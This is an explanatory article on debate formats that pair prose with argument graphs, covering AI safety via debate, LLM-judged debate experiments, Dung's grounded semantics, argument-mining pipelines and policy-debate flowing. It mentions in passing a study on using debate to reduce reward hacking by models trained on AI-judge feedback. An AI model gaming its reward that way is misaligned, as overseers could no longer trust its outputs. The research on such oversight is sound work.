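# Debate formats that combine prose with an extracted, judge-built or declared argument structure

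## Prose debates, argument graphs and the formats between them

In a debate, two sides argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge decides between them. The judge may have only the speeches, or may have a diagram in which every claim is a point and every reply is an arrow to the claim it answers. Several formats between these two combine ordinary prose with a record of how the arguments connect. A program may extract this record from the transcript afterwards, the judge may build it by taking structured notes, or the debaters may declare it themselves by posting labelled claims with text attached. Competitive debating and some online discussion tools have their own versions of this. Much of the recent interest comes from AI safety, where researchers hope debate will let people supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

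### AI debate and its usual prose form

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on a simple game. Two systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner; one side's gain is the other's loss. The judge can be much less capable than the debaters, because finding the flaws in an answer is the opponent's job. Irving and his co-authors compare this to the board game Go, where a novice who could never evaluate a professional's move can still read the score at the end. The whole proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical matter that could turn out differently in different settings. (The word "debate" also has another use in AI research, for methods in which several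 models discuss a question and then take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) keeps the two apart, and the formats below all belong to the kind with a judge.)

Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. Each objection responds to the statement just before it, and a debater who switches to a new line of argument, such as Alice suddenly proposing Hawaii, loses. The debate therefore follows a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues hope that a path chosen by two strong opponents is good evidence about the whole tree. Readers don't need a diagram to follow the debate, because the order of speaking shows which statement each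 reply answers.

Prose debates in current research are looser than that. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defend opposite statements about scientific and technical developments that few people know well. One pair concerned whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s held back an existing market or merely funded exploratory research. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, so a full debate ran to about 600 words. Both wrote at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds, and neither could concede. In the basic version, a single judge chose a statement and gave a confidence level, read the transcript, and then chose again.

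Human judges in that version went from 41.3% correct before the debate to 57.6% after it. A comparison group, who questioned a single AI adviser arguing for one side, did not improve. Results were mixed when weaker AI models judged. GPT-5.2 rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance. Plain prose debate can therefore help judges, at least human ones on this sort of material, so any format that adds structure has to improve on a method that already partly works.

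Short turns are common in this research. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a paper on using debate to train models on feedback from an AI judge, reports experiments with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on critiques and rebuttals. The judge sees only the debaters' visible text, not their private reasoning.

Even 100 words can hold two or three separate points, and the judge has to match replies to claims while reading. Carro and colleagues told their AI judges to analyse the key arguments on each side, but the transcript they gave them didn't mark which sentence answered which. Because both debaters write at once, a reply comes at least one round after the claim, perhaps next to a new point about something else.

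### What prose leaves to the reader

Prose is good at conveying context and nuance. "Batteries fail in winter" might mean that every battery dies in the cold or that some lose a little range, and the surrounding sentences usually make clear which. Speakers can also hedge, attach conditions, concede part of a point, or explain why an example matters. An argument graph drops most of this, but it shows which arguments answer which in a form that another person can check. Anyone who doubts that one argument answers another can point to the arrow between them and say why.

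*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) illustrates the difference between argument graphs and prose debates by converting graphs into prose. It starts from debates in which every argument has a labelled link to the one it supports or attacks. To make input for a language model, it keeps the text and order of the arguments but removes the links. The result looks like an ordinary conversation, and the model has to work out which argument each one responds to.

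Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, found that readers of the same dialogue often disagree about how its statements relate. They showed 40 people a dialogue of six statements about whether hospital staff need flu shots, a step at a time, and asked whether one statement was a good reason for another, a good reason against it, or related in some way the reader couldn't name. The researchers wrote the dialogue with a minimal set of attacks in mind. At no step did more than half of the participants mark all of those attacks, and at the last step only 30% did. Seven of the 40 marked them all at every step. Most participants noticed which statements were related but had difficulty naming the kind of connection.

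The study was small, and its participants were paid online workers reading a dialogue written for the study, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to other debates. But the participants had passed language and comprehension checks, and the text was short and tidy compared with most transcripts. The results therefore make it hard to believe that a piece of prose has one correct graph that any careful reader would draw.

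### Attack graphs and grounded semantics

An argument graph represents arguments as nodes joined by directed links. An attack link runs from an argument to one it counts against, and a support link runs from an argument to one it counts in favour of. The standard theory, from *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995), uses only attack links. Its framework consists of a set of arguments and a relation that lists which of them attack which. The arguments have no inner structure, so they are distinguished only by what they attack and what attacks them.

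Dung wanted a precise version of the saying that the one who has the last word laughs best. In his definition, a set S of arguments defends an argument x if, for every argument that attacks x, some member of S attacks that attacker. He then calls x acceptable with respect to S, and F(S) is the set of all arguments acceptable with respect to S. The grounded extension comes from applying F repeatedly, starting with the empty set. The first pass gives the arguments that nothing attacks, since the empty set can't defend anything. The second adds the arguments that those defend, and in a finite graph the process continues until a pass adds nothing new. The set at that point is the grounded extension, and the rule that accepts exactly its members is called grounded semantics. This amounts to accepting every argument that nothing attacks, rejecting every argument that an accepted one attacks, and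 repeating with the arguments that remain. Every graph has exactly one grounded extension, so two people who agree on the graph will get the same result.

Some arguments may end up neither accepted nor rejected. In Dung's example, two people from warring countries argue over who is blocking negotiations. One says that the other's government refuses to recognise his, and the other replies that the refusal is mutual. These two arguments attack each other, and nothing else attacks either. If the exchange stops there, the grounded extension is empty, because the rule is cautious and doesn't break ties. If the first speaker adds that the other government is a terrorist one and so doesn't deserve recognition, nothing attacks this new argument. It defeats the reply, so the opening argument is accepted too.

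A retrospective published 25 years after Dung's paper, and reusing its title, *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, shows how much detail the abstraction discards. It sets out three small disputes, about vegetarian diets, vaccination programmes and the choice between two drugs. All three have the same four-node graph, so the calculation treats them as the same debate. This is the method's appeal, since one rule covers every subject, but it is also largely what critics dislike. Later work added support links and many other features. Gradual semantics gives each argument a number instead of a yes or no, computed from a starting strength and the strengths of its attackers and supporters. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) apply it to debate transcripts in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*.

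### The electric-bus example

A small invented debate will serve for comparing the formats. Two speakers, A and B, are arguing about a city's bus fleet.

> A opens: "The city should buy electric buses." B disagrees: "Batteries fail in winter. And they cost twice as much." A answers: "Last winter's trial lost only 8% of range. Fuel savings repay the difference in six years."

That makes five arguments. A0 is the proposal to buy electric buses. B1 (batteries fail in winter) and B2 (they cost twice as much) both attack it. A1 (the trial lost only 8% of range) attacks B1, and A2 (fuel savings repay the difference in six years) attacks B2. As a graph, with arrows for attacks:

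```
A1 (only 8% of range lost)  →  B1 (batteries fail in winter)  →  A0 (buy electric buses)
A2 (repaid in six years)    →  B2 (cost twice as much)        →  A0 (buy electric buses)
```

The grounded result takes two passes. The first accepts A1 and A2 because nothing attacks them, so F(∅) = {A1, A2} in the notation above. A1 attacks B1 and A2 attacks B2, so B1 and B2 are rejected. The second pass also accepts A0 because both of its attackers have been rejected, giving F({A1, A2}) = {A0, A1, A2}. A third pass gives the same set, and Speaker A wins.

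*Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory* (Jha, Belardinelli and Toni, 2019) treats the graph itself as a game and gets the same result. A proponent puts forward A0. An opponent may attack it with any argument that has an arrow to it, and the proponent must answer each time, until every line of attack runs out. If the opponent tries B1, the proponent plays A1 and the line ends; if the opponent tries B2, A2 ends it. The proponent must be ready on both branches, whereas the holiday debate of Irving and colleagues would follow only one, so one has to trust the opponent to have picked the better objection.

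Two features of the example will matter later. First, A's last sentence never mentions the purchase price. A person who has followed the exchange sees at once that "the difference" must mean the difference in cost, but the arrow from A2 to B2 exists only because somebody made that inference, and a record without it would give a different result. Second, the grounded calculation accepts A1 and A2 only because nobody attacked them. A judge with only the prose might well wonder how cold last winter was, or whether the buses will last six years, but no step of the calculation addresses either question.

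### Who makes the record

The formats between prose and graph differ most usefully in who writes the record, and when.

An extractor lets the debaters speak or write as they like. After the debate, a program, or sometimes a person, turns the transcript into a graph. The automatic version is called argument mining. *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (Castagna, Kökciyan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a pipeline with two main stages, one that finds the arguments in the text and one that predicts the relations between them. Some tools don't aim at a graph of attacks. *Conch* (2025), a system for analysing competitive debates, uses GPT-4 to cut transcripts into short blocks of argument, and organises the content by points of clash, then by the disagreements within each, then by the viewpoints on either side. For the bus debate, an extractor would have to infer from the text alone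 what "the difference" refers to.

A judge can make the record during the debate. In American policy debate, a competitive form with fast speeches and many arguments, judges take notes that debaters call the flow. They give each speech its own column and write each response beside the argument it answers. Our judge would put A2 in the row for B2 if she made the connection while A was speaking.

Debaters can also declare the structure themselves as they argue. Each contribution is then a typed node, which the debater labels as a claim, an objection or a piece of evidence, attaches to the node it answers, and explains in prose underneath. To use the point about fuel savings against B2, Speaker A would have to file it as a reply to B2. Readers would then know what it was meant to answer, though A could still attach it to an objection it doesn't answer.

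People who favour different arrangements tend to disagree about four things. The first is where errors enter, since an extractor can misread a sentence, a judge can miss one, and a debater can mislabel one. The second is whether the judge should treat an argument with no recorded answer as conceded or still assess its merit. The third is who should control the record, since whoever writes it has some power to tilt it. The fourth is whether the verdict should follow from the record by a fixed rule, as it did for the buses, or be left to a judge who uses the record as a guide and goes back to the prose to decide.

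## Extracting the graph from the transcript after the debate

If a program builds the graph after the debate, the debaters don't have to learn a notation or stop to label their replies, and they can answer two objections in a single sentence. The transcript is still available alongside the graph, so a reader who doubts an arrow can check the passage it came from.

Supporters can also appeal to fairness. One extractor reads the whole transcript under one set of instructions, so neither side writes its own record.

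Perhaps the best argument for extracting the graph after the debate is that nobody has to get it right the first time. In *PAKT*, Plenz, Heinisch and colleagues (2024) built a graph from debate.org, a website where people answered questions such as "Should animal hunting be banned?" with a yes or no and a written explanation. The site went offline in June 2022, but its text survives. They took 24,646 arguments on 140 questions, treated each explanation as a premise and had ChatGPT write the conclusion it led to. In a check on the hunting question, annotators accepted 94 of 99 conclusions. The program that matched arguments with counterarguments did much worse. When annotators judged which of two arguments, if either, more strongly attacked a third, it agreed with them only 40% of the time. Still, anyone with a better matching program can run it on the same text without having to find the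 people who wrote it.

Extraction can also map material that nobody would have structured by hand. *Guided Sensemaking* (2026), a paper on AI agents that assist group deliberation, describes earlier projects in which language models turned meeting transcripts and many public comments on policy into simplified argument maps.

### The steps, on the bus debate

An extractor first splits the text into argument units. In the bus debate each sentence is one unit, so splitting at the full stops gives the correct five units. If A had joined the last two sentences with "and", the same rule would have produced one unit that answers two different objections.

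Next, the extractor discards whatever isn't argument, which in a real debate includes greetings, thanks and the chair calling on the next speaker. The bus debate has nothing to discard.

Some systems then rewrite each unit so that it makes sense on its own, which means stating what a careful reader would infer without noticing. B says, "Batteries fail in winter. And they cost twice as much." Grammatically, "they" could be the batteries, since B hasn't mentioned buses. B almost certainly means the buses, and presumably means that they cost twice as much as diesel ones, though nobody in the debate has mentioned diesel. A's "difference" then has to be the difference in cost between the two.

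Then the extractor classifies the units. Schemes vary, but a common one has a major claim (the main point of the text), claims that bear directly on it, and premises that support or oppose those claims. Under this scheme, A0 is the major claim, B1 and B2 are claims, and A1 and A2 are premises.

The harder job is deciding which units are linked. Direction matters, so five units give 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs, only four of which are linked. With n units there are n(n − 1) pairs, so a transcript of 100 units has 9,900. Nearly all of them are unrelated, and a program that links even a small share of the unrelated pairs will fill the graph with arrows that nobody intended.

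Each link also needs a label, attack or support. All four links in the bus debate are attacks, but an extractor could easily mislabel A2. Saving money on fuel is a good reason to buy electric buses, so the extractor could record A2 as support for A0 instead of as an attack on B2. This would be a missed reply, because the prose answers B2 but the record doesn't include the answer.

Finally, the extractor assembles the graph. Lenz, Sahitaj and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an Argument Mining Pipeline Transforming Texts to Argument Graphs*, tried three ways of doing this. Their simplest method attaches every unit directly to the major claim. Another attaches the claims to the major claim and each premise to the nearest claim in the text. The remaining method uses the confidence of the program that labels support and attack to choose partners for each unit. On the bus debate, the two simpler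 methods would give these graphs:

```
All to the major claim:   B1, B2, A1, A2  →  A0
Nearest claim:            B1, B2  →  A0        A1, A2  →  B2
Intended:                 A1  →  B1  →  A0     A2  →  B2  →  A0
```

Attaching premises to the nearest claim makes sense for an essay, because writers usually put a reason beside the point it supports. In a debate, the answer to a point comes in the next speaker's turn, so this rule wrongly records the result of the winter trial as an attack on the objection about cost.

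### Several steps or one

Each of these steps works on the output of the one before. A single-step system produces the whole graph from the transcript at once, increasingly with one prompt to a large language model. In *Designing and Analysing Argument Mining Pipelines*, Bhargava, Tonelli and Martín-Rodilla (2026) reviewed 164 studies published up to June 2025 and found both designs in use. Separate steps let people inspect and score each intermediate result, but they take more engineering and need training data for each task. A single step is less transparent, but it needs relatively little computing and can take account of how the decisions depend on each other.

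The bus debate contains a dependency of this kind. "Last winter's trial lost only 8% of range" looks like a plain report of fact until one sees that it answers B1. A program that discards non-arguments before it looks for links has to classify the sentence before finding that link.

Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, nevertheless chose separate steps. In their view, language models that do everything in one pass often fail to maintain structure over long texts, and without an explicit scheme their graphs are hard to compare across documents. Debates offer another reason to separate the steps. If the arrow from A2 to B2 is missing, the losing side will want to know whether the program dropped the sentence, misread "the difference" or found the link but mislabelled it. They can check this in a multi-step system, whereas a single-step system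 usually leaves only the finished graph to inspect.

### What the conversation adds

Unlike an essay, a debate has turns, and their order carries information that no single sentence contains. *Recognising Argumentation In Dialogical Context* (2014) gives an example. Bob says that we should increase funding for science, Alice asks "Why?", and Bob replies that science is necessary for successful industry. Nothing in Bob's reply marks it as a reason, but Alice's question shows that it is one.

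Inference Anchoring Theory bases its method of recording debates on this observation. *Theoretical foundations for illocutionary structure parsing* (Budzynska, Janier and colleagues, 2016) explains it with the example of someone who enters the room just as Bob replies. The newcomer can tell that Bob is asserting something, but not that he is arguing for anything, because the argument lies in the step from question to reply.

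The theory therefore keeps two layers. One holds the utterances in order, each labelled with its speaker, and a connection for every step from one utterance to another. The other holds the propositions, which are the contents of the utterances reworded to stand alone, and the links between them. Connections across the layers record what a speaker was doing, such as asserting, asking, challenging, arguing or disagreeing. Asserting connects to a single utterance, while arguing connects to the step between two, in this case from "Why?" to the sentence about industry. A program can use this as a rule and, when an assertion follows a challenge, propose a support link from the assertion to the claim that the other speaker challenged.

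Questions can also state a position. Budzynska and colleagues discuss an exchange about British conduct in Kenya in the 1950s, from the BBC radio programme *Moral Maze*. One speaker calls it "a ghastly aberration". The other replies: "Or was it in fact typical?" He then asks whether it was the product of an unsustainable policy. Without openly claiming anything, he has put forward a view and a reason for it. But recording his questions as plain assertions would lose information, because asking makes it easier to retreat when challenged and invites the other side to agree. The theory has a category for utterances that ask and assert together.

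A bare "No" is the extreme case, with no content of its own to turn into a proposition, so the theory records a disagreement with the statement that the speaker rejects. Anyone who converts this record into one of Dung's attack graphs has to choose whether to make the "No" an argument. If A had answered B1 with only "No" and the extractor made that an argument, grounded semantics would accept it as readily as the trial result, since nothing attacks either. If the extractor left it out, B1 would look unanswered even though A had rejected it.

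### QT30 and DialAM-2024

*QT30* (Hautli-Janisz, Kikteva and colleagues, 2022) is the largest test of the theory on real debate. It covers 30 episodes of *Question Time*, a BBC programme in which audience members put questions to a panel of five public figures, and contains 19,842 utterances from more than 400 speakers. Annotators cut each transcript into passages of about 150 to 250 words and mapped each passage, and a second annotator reviewed every map. A separate pass added links between passages, but over 90% of links were within a single passage.

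One example shows how much interpretation the extraction takes. An audience member asks whether the pledges at a climate summit are a glimmer of hope or "more blah blah blah" without Russia, India and China on board. A panellist calls the question pertinent, agrees that the big countries are needed, and says the situation is a little better than the question suggests. In three sentences he restates the question, supports its premise and attacks its pessimism, and the map has a separate link for each.

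An episode yields 500 to 1,000 propositions and 200 to 500 links. Even with 500 propositions, a program has to find those links among 249,500 possible ordered pairs.

The annotators marked 5,205 supports and 4,637 rephrasings but only 976 attacks. In 636 of the attacks, the speaker opposed a statement they had voiced themselves. People often report a view in order to reject it. One panellist, for example, described official guidance that Afghans could safely be returned to Kabul, "which I find absurd". An extractor built to find attacks only between opposing sides would miss such attacks. The whole collection has only 340 attacks between different speakers to train a program on, and these are the links that matter most in a debate between two sides.

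The 38 annotators reached an agreement score of 0.56, which Hautli-Janisz and colleagues call moderate. The score combines agreement on how to divide the text, which links to draw and what the speakers were doing. Earlier collections had reached about 0.75, in one case with only two annotators. Moderate agreement is unsurprising given Polberg and Hunter's results on the flu-shot dialogue, but it affects every score below, because researchers grade programs against one careful reading among several possible ones.

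DialAM-2024 was the first shared competition on mining arguments from dialogue. Entrants received text already divided into utterances and propositions, and had to find the links between propositions and the connections between utterances and propositions. *KNOWCOMP POKEMON Team at DialAM-2024* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an entry that first predicted whether two propositions were linked, then identified the kind of link. For training, the team paired each linked example with a random unlinked one so that the program would learn to recognize when there was no link.

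Zheng and colleagues compared asking in two stages with choosing among support, attack, rephrasing and no link in one step. They measured F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a program finds most of what it should and reports little that it shouldn't. Asking in two stages raised F1 from about 0.05 to about 0.3 under one of the competition's two scoring methods, but lowered it from about 0.5 to 0.36 at best under the other. The researchers judged the two-stage version better overall. It took first place for links between propositions under the second method, though with an F1 of only 0.31.

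### An early pipeline and a recent one

Lenz and colleagues had built a complete pipeline four years earlier. It treated each sentence as a possible unit, sorted the sentences using clues such as length, position and typical argument words, and then labelled the links between them as support or attack. The classifier that labelled the links was trained on debates from Kialo, a website where users post arguments for and against each other's claims. Its labels were correct about 68% of the time in English. When the classifier's confidence was low, the pipeline recorded support.

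On the German texts in the test, that default worked so well that calling every link a support scored best. Nearly all the links in those texts were supports, so the high score is weak evidence of how the policy would perform on debates. It would get all four links in the bus example wrong.

The pipeline reproduced few of the links that human annotators had drawn, at best about one in ten for the German texts. But an expert who hadn't seen the human version of one graph thought the program's links were reasonable, even though they included only an eighth of the human links. Low agreement with one reference graph therefore doesn't show whether the program's links are wrong or just different from the annotators'.

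The system of Pirozelli and colleagues, from May 2026, uses a language model for each step. After finding the units, it identifies the main conclusion and finds the other units that support or attack it. It then repeats this search for each of those units, always with the full text as input. In the bus debate, it would start from A0, find B1 and B2, then find A1 for B1 and A2 for B2. Further steps attach any units left over.

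As optional steps, the system can add unstated premises and distinguish an attack on a statement from an attack on the inference drawn from it. For A2, an unstated premise might be that the buses will run for at least six years. If B replied that last winter was unusually mild, B would be accepting the 8% figure but denying that it shows much about an ordinary winter.

The system's ban on loops fits debate badly. The ban is meant to stop a conclusion from supporting its own premise, but two arguments that attack each other also form a loop, as in Dung's example of the blocked negotiations. The system merges the units in a loop into one, so the graph no longer shows the disagreement between them.

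Pirozelli and colleagues ran two different tests. One used 42 short arguments from a textbook, with diagrams by the book's author. The arguments averaged 332 characters, not quite twice the length of the bus debate. The system identified the main conclusion 92.5% of the time and scored an F1 of 0.76 for finding the units. It got 81% of links right, though this figure leaves out arguments in which fewer than two units matched the diagram. Two annotators gave the graphs average ratings of 2.96 out of 3 for completeness and 2.92 for faithfulness to the text. A language model can therefore draw a graph that people find sensible when the reasoning is short, tidy and by one author.

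The other test used standard collections of biomedical abstracts and student essays, and from raw text the results were poor. A unit counted only if its boundaries matched the human version exactly, so an extra word at the edge could lose the unit and every link attached to it. The picture changed when the researchers supplied the correct units, as it had for Lenz and colleagues:

| Test | Score for links, from raw text | Score for links, with units supplied |
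|---|---|---|
| Lenz and colleagues, German texts | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Lenz and colleagues, student essays | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Pirozelli and colleagues, biomedical abstracts | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Pirozelli and colleagues, student essays | 0.004 | 0.23 |

(The two teams measured links differently, so only comparisons within a row are safe. Lenz and colleagues also supplied the major claim in the right-hand column, which accounts for much of their gain.)

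Pirozelli and colleagues report that their system beat a 2022 system by almost 12 points on the abstracts. But this compares their system's score when it was given the units with what appears to be the older system's score from raw text. From raw text, the older system scored 0.40 and theirs scored 0.21.

The table suggests that an easy way to improve a debate format is to have debaters number their points or put each one on its own line. The extractor would then not have to infer where one argument stops and the next begins. Debaters would still write freely within each point and wouldn't have to say what it answers.

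The researchers also found that the graphs varied considerably when they ran the system again on the same text, and they suggest producing several and keeping the most coherent. This somewhat weakens the argument that the method is fair. Both sides face the same instructions, but a second run might connect A2 to B2 when the first did not.

### Debating each link

*From Argument Components to Graphs* (Baba and Chudziak, 2026) uses a small debate to decide uncertain links between argument units. A language model called the manager first estimates how likely support, attack and no link are for each pair of units. If it is confident enough in one answer, the system accepts that answer. Otherwise, the system randomly assigns the two most likely answers to a proponent and an opponent, who argue for two rounds. A stronger model then judges the debate. It is told to penalise leaps that the text doesn't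 back up and to choose "no link" if neither side makes its case. The aim is to catch a common failure, in which a language model invents a plausible connection and then defends it when asked to check its own work.

They tested this on 2,407 pairs from 80 student essays. Their main measure was macro F1, which averages the scores for the three labels so rare attacks count as much as common non-links.

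| Method | Pairs debated | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Manager alone | 0% | 0.562 |
| Debate when the manager's confidence is 70% or less | 14% | 0.585 |
| Debate on every pair | 100% | 0.561 |
| Stronger model alone, no debate | 0% | 0.578 |

Debating every pair barely increased the number of correct answers, since it corrected 249 of the manager's answers and made 236 wrong. The manager was usually right when it was already confident, but a debater on the wrong side could still argue persuasively. Debating only the uncertain pairs corrected 84 answers and made 48 wrong.

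However, the advantage over just asking the stronger model is tiny, and Baba and Chudziak didn't test whether it could be due to chance. They also appear to have chosen the 70% threshold by comparing results on the same 2,407 pairs, which would inflate the winning version's score. Only 42 of the pairs were attacks. It is plausible that extra checking should go to doubtful links, but the evidence for this way of checking them is weak.

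The system also would not transfer directly to debates. It received the correct units in advance and considered only pairs within the same paragraph. The paragraph limit works for essays, but all four links in the bus debate run from one speaker's turn to another's. If each turn were treated as a paragraph, the system would not consider any of them.

### Results with newer models

Simply prompting more capable language models hasn't solved the problem. *Swiss4Arg* (October 2026) tests GPT-5.4, without giving it any examples, on a collection of texts that each appear in several Swiss languages. In German, the model scored a macro F1 of 0.54 for sorting text into claims, premises and non-argument, while SwissBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task, scored 0.87. The French results were nearly the same.

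Training helped much less with links. The researchers scored links only for units that a model had already classified correctly, and required both the right kind of link and the right target. Neither model managed this even half the time. The GPT-5.4 figures don't show what a well-built system could do today, because OpenAI has since released stronger models and a prompt without examples gives a model almost no help. SwissBERT's results are better evidence that links are hard to extract, because it was trained for the task and still often chose the wrong target.

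*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) covers models up to GPT-5.2. According to Baba and Chudziak's summary, the models give different answers when the prompt is reworded, match arguments to the wrong claims, and have trouble detecting implicit criticism. A2 is implicit criticism, because it never mentions the purchase price.

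## The judge's own record: flowing in policy debate

In American policy debate, the judge records how the arguments connect while the debaters are still speaking, and the debaters make an effort to help. An extractor works from a finished transcript and can't ask a speaker what she meant.

Two teams of two students debate a resolution, for example that Congress should set an education policy to raise achievement in secondary schools. They usually keep the same resolution for a whole academic year and switch sides from round to round. The affirmative team proposes a specific plan that would carry out the resolution. The negative team argues that the plan is a bad idea, or that it doesn't fall under the resolution at all. Each debater gives a constructive speech, which builds arguments, and later a shorter rebuttal, which narrows them down. Snider (2008), in *The Code of the Debater*, a textbook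 for beginners, gives this order:

| Speech | Minutes | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| First affirmative constructive | 8 | Present a problem and a plan to solve it |
| First negative constructive | 8 | Attack the plan and raise new issues |
| Second affirmative constructive | 8 | Answer the attacks; last chance for new affirmative issues |
| Second negative constructive | 8 | Reply on some issues; last chance for new negative issues |
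| First negative rebuttal | 4 | Reply on the remaining issues |
| First affirmative rebuttal | 4 | Answer both of the last two speeches |
| Second negative rebuttal | 4 | Choose the winning issues and explain why they matter most |
| Second affirmative rebuttal | 4 | Do the same for the affirmative |

The table gives high-school times. College constructives last nine minutes, and rebuttals are now usually a minute or two longer than shown. After each constructive, an opponent questions the speaker for three minutes. The negative team speaks twice in a row in the middle, so with these times the affirmative team has four minutes in its first rebuttal to answer twelve minutes of argument. In return, the affirmative team speaks last.

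### Sheets, columns and empty spaces

The flow is a set of sheets, one for each major issue. *Intermediate Debate Skills*, a coaching curriculum, gives every advantage of the plan, every disadvantage and every counterplan (a rival proposal from the negative team) its own sheet. Snider divides each sheet into seven columns for the eight speeches, because the two consecutive negative speeches can share a column.

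A judge writes the first speech down the left-hand side, in a few words per argument. When a later speaker answers an argument, the judge writes the answer in that speech's column, directly to the right of the argument. In *Big Questions Judge Training*, a guide to a related format, the National Speech & Debate Association advises judges to use a different coloured pen for each side. If nobody answers an argument, the judge leaves the space beside it blank. If the side that made the argument later extends it, the judge draws an arrow from the original argument across to the current column.

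This is how a judge might flow the bus debate, with a column ready for B's next speech:

| A's opening | B's reply | A's answer | B's next speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy elec. buses | 1. Batts fail in winter | Trial: only 8% range lost | |
| | 2. Cost 2× | Fuel savings repay in 6 yrs | |

Each row follows one line of attack from left to right, so these two rows contain the same four attack links as the graph. The judge doesn't have to label the links as attacks, because an entry in the other side's column is normally an answer to the entry on its left.

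The columns also record when each side had the chance to speak, which a graph of attacks leaves out. Both cells on the right are empty because B hasn't replied yet. If B's next speech covers only the winter trial, the lower cell stays empty and A's point about fuel savings becomes a dropped argument. In Dung's framework, A2 looks the same before and after that speech, since nothing attacks it in either case.

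Rows are awkward when one answer meets several objections. For example, a speaker might answer worries about both winter and cost by saying that the city can test a few buses for a year. The judge then has to write the answer twice or draw a bracket around both objections. In *A Guide to IPDA/NPDA Debate*, a student handbook for two other formats, Watson tells debaters to announce when they are grouping arguments like this, because the judge may otherwise write the answer in one row and think the debater dropped the other arguments.

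### How debaters help the judge

Debaters plan their speeches around the judge's flow. They usually begin with a roadmap, which lists, in order, the issues they will cover, so the judge can arrange her sheets. During the speech, they use signposts to tell her when they are moving to another sheet or another argument on the same one. Snider recommends opening each argument with a short label that the judge can write down, and keeping prepared labels to four words at most.

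He teaches a four-part formula for answers, made up of "they say", "we disagree", "because" and "therefore". In the bus debate, A would say something like: "They say, number two, that electric buses cost twice as much. We disagree, because fuel savings repay the extra cost in six years. Therefore, the price is no reason to reject the plan." This adds about twenty words to the speech, but nobody has to work out what "the difference" refers to, which is the hardest inference for an extractor.

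Snider labels independent reasons with numbers and the steps of a chain with letters. An opponent has to answer every numbered reason but can defeat a chain by breaking any one step. B might argue that (A) electric buses are expensive, (B) the city would pay for them by cutting the school budget, and (C) those cuts would harm pupils. If A shows that the bus money comes from a separate fund, step (B) fails and so does the whole argument. But if B gives three numbered reasons against the buses and A refutes one, the other two remain.

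Debaters therefore propose the structure aloud, and the judge decides it when she writes her flow. She can put an answer in a different row from the one the speaker named if she thinks it belongs there. As with extraction, the debaters never have to produce a graph.

### From the flow to a decision

At the end of the round, the judge looks over her sheets and decides who won each issue and how convincingly. According to Snider, she first asks whether the plan falls under the resolution, because the affirmative team can lose on that alone. If it does fall under the resolution, she weighs the plan's benefits against its costs. He expresses this as an inequality, and the affirmative team wins if

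```
S × I × V  >  D
```

Here S is the size of the problem, I is the share of it that existing policies won't solve, V is the share of that unsolved part that the plan would solve, and D is the harm that the plan would cause. If the negative team has offered a competing counterplan, the judge adds its advantage to D. In Snider's example, 10,000 people a year die in rear-end collisions, existing measures won't prevent 80% of those deaths, and required changes to car design would prevent half of that 80%. The plan would save 10,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 4,000 lives. If it would also cause 5,000 deaths, the negative team wins.

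Judges rarely have such neat figures, and debaters spend much of the last two speeches arguing about how to compare the issues. Snider advises them to compare the size and likelihood of each outcome, how soon it would happen, and how good the evidence is. He also warns that a dropped point doesn't automatically decide the round.

A judge with a flow can conclude that winter reduces the buses' range by 8%, treat this as a small disadvantage, and weigh it against the benefits. The grounded calculation on the bus graph instead rejects B1 as soon as it accepts A1. In this respect, the judge's reasoning is closer to gradual semantics, where an attack can weaken an argument without eliminating it, though she follows no fixed formula.

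### Why late speeches can't add new arguments

In the rebuttals, debaters may read new evidence and develop positions from the constructives, but they may not introduce new positions. Suppose A waited until the final speech to say that electric buses would cut asthma rates. B would have no speech left to answer it, and the judge's flow would have an empty space beside the argument. Grounded semantics has no rule against new arguments in rebuttals, and would accept the asthma argument because it is unanswered.

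The ban can't cover every new sentence, because the second negative constructive may raise new issues and the affirmative team's first chance to reply is its first rebuttal. A judge can use the flow to tell a fresh reply from a new issue. The reply has something to its left in the same row, while the asthma argument would need a new row that starts in the last column. In one of the formats Watson describes, debaters can also interrupt to report a breach of the rules, most often to complain about new material in a side's last speech.

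### The case for letting the judge keep the record

The judge has to decide the debate using her record, so she can write more about issues that seem likely to settle the round and less about side points. An extractor with general instructions has no particular decision to make, so it may record both in equal detail.

A live record also lets the debaters correct mistakes. An important argument usually comes up in several speeches, and each repetition gives the judge another chance to hear it properly and connect it to the right row. The four debaters also keep their own flows. If B claims that nobody answered the point about cost, A can use the next speech to identify the answer and repeat it, and the judge can fill in the space before she decides. A reply that an extractor misses after the debate stays missing unless somebody checks the graph against the transcript.

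Debaters can also adjust to the judge because they can see her. Snider tells them to watch for signs of confusion, to slow down for some judges and to leave out jargon for others. But they can't see her notes, so they may never learn that she wrote a crucial answer in the wrong row.

### Speed, mishearing and private shorthand

People talk faster than they can write, and some policy debaters speak very fast on purpose. The National Speech & Debate Association's guide therefore advises judges to listen for emphasis and signposts and note the main points rather than try to get every word. This is sensible, but it means the flow records only part of what was said, and a judge can easily miss a qualification that the speaker doesn't emphasize.

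Debaters who miss something can ask about it in cross-examination or check with a partner. The judge has no partner, so if she mishears a number or loses her place while turning to another sheet, she depends on the speakers to return to the point.

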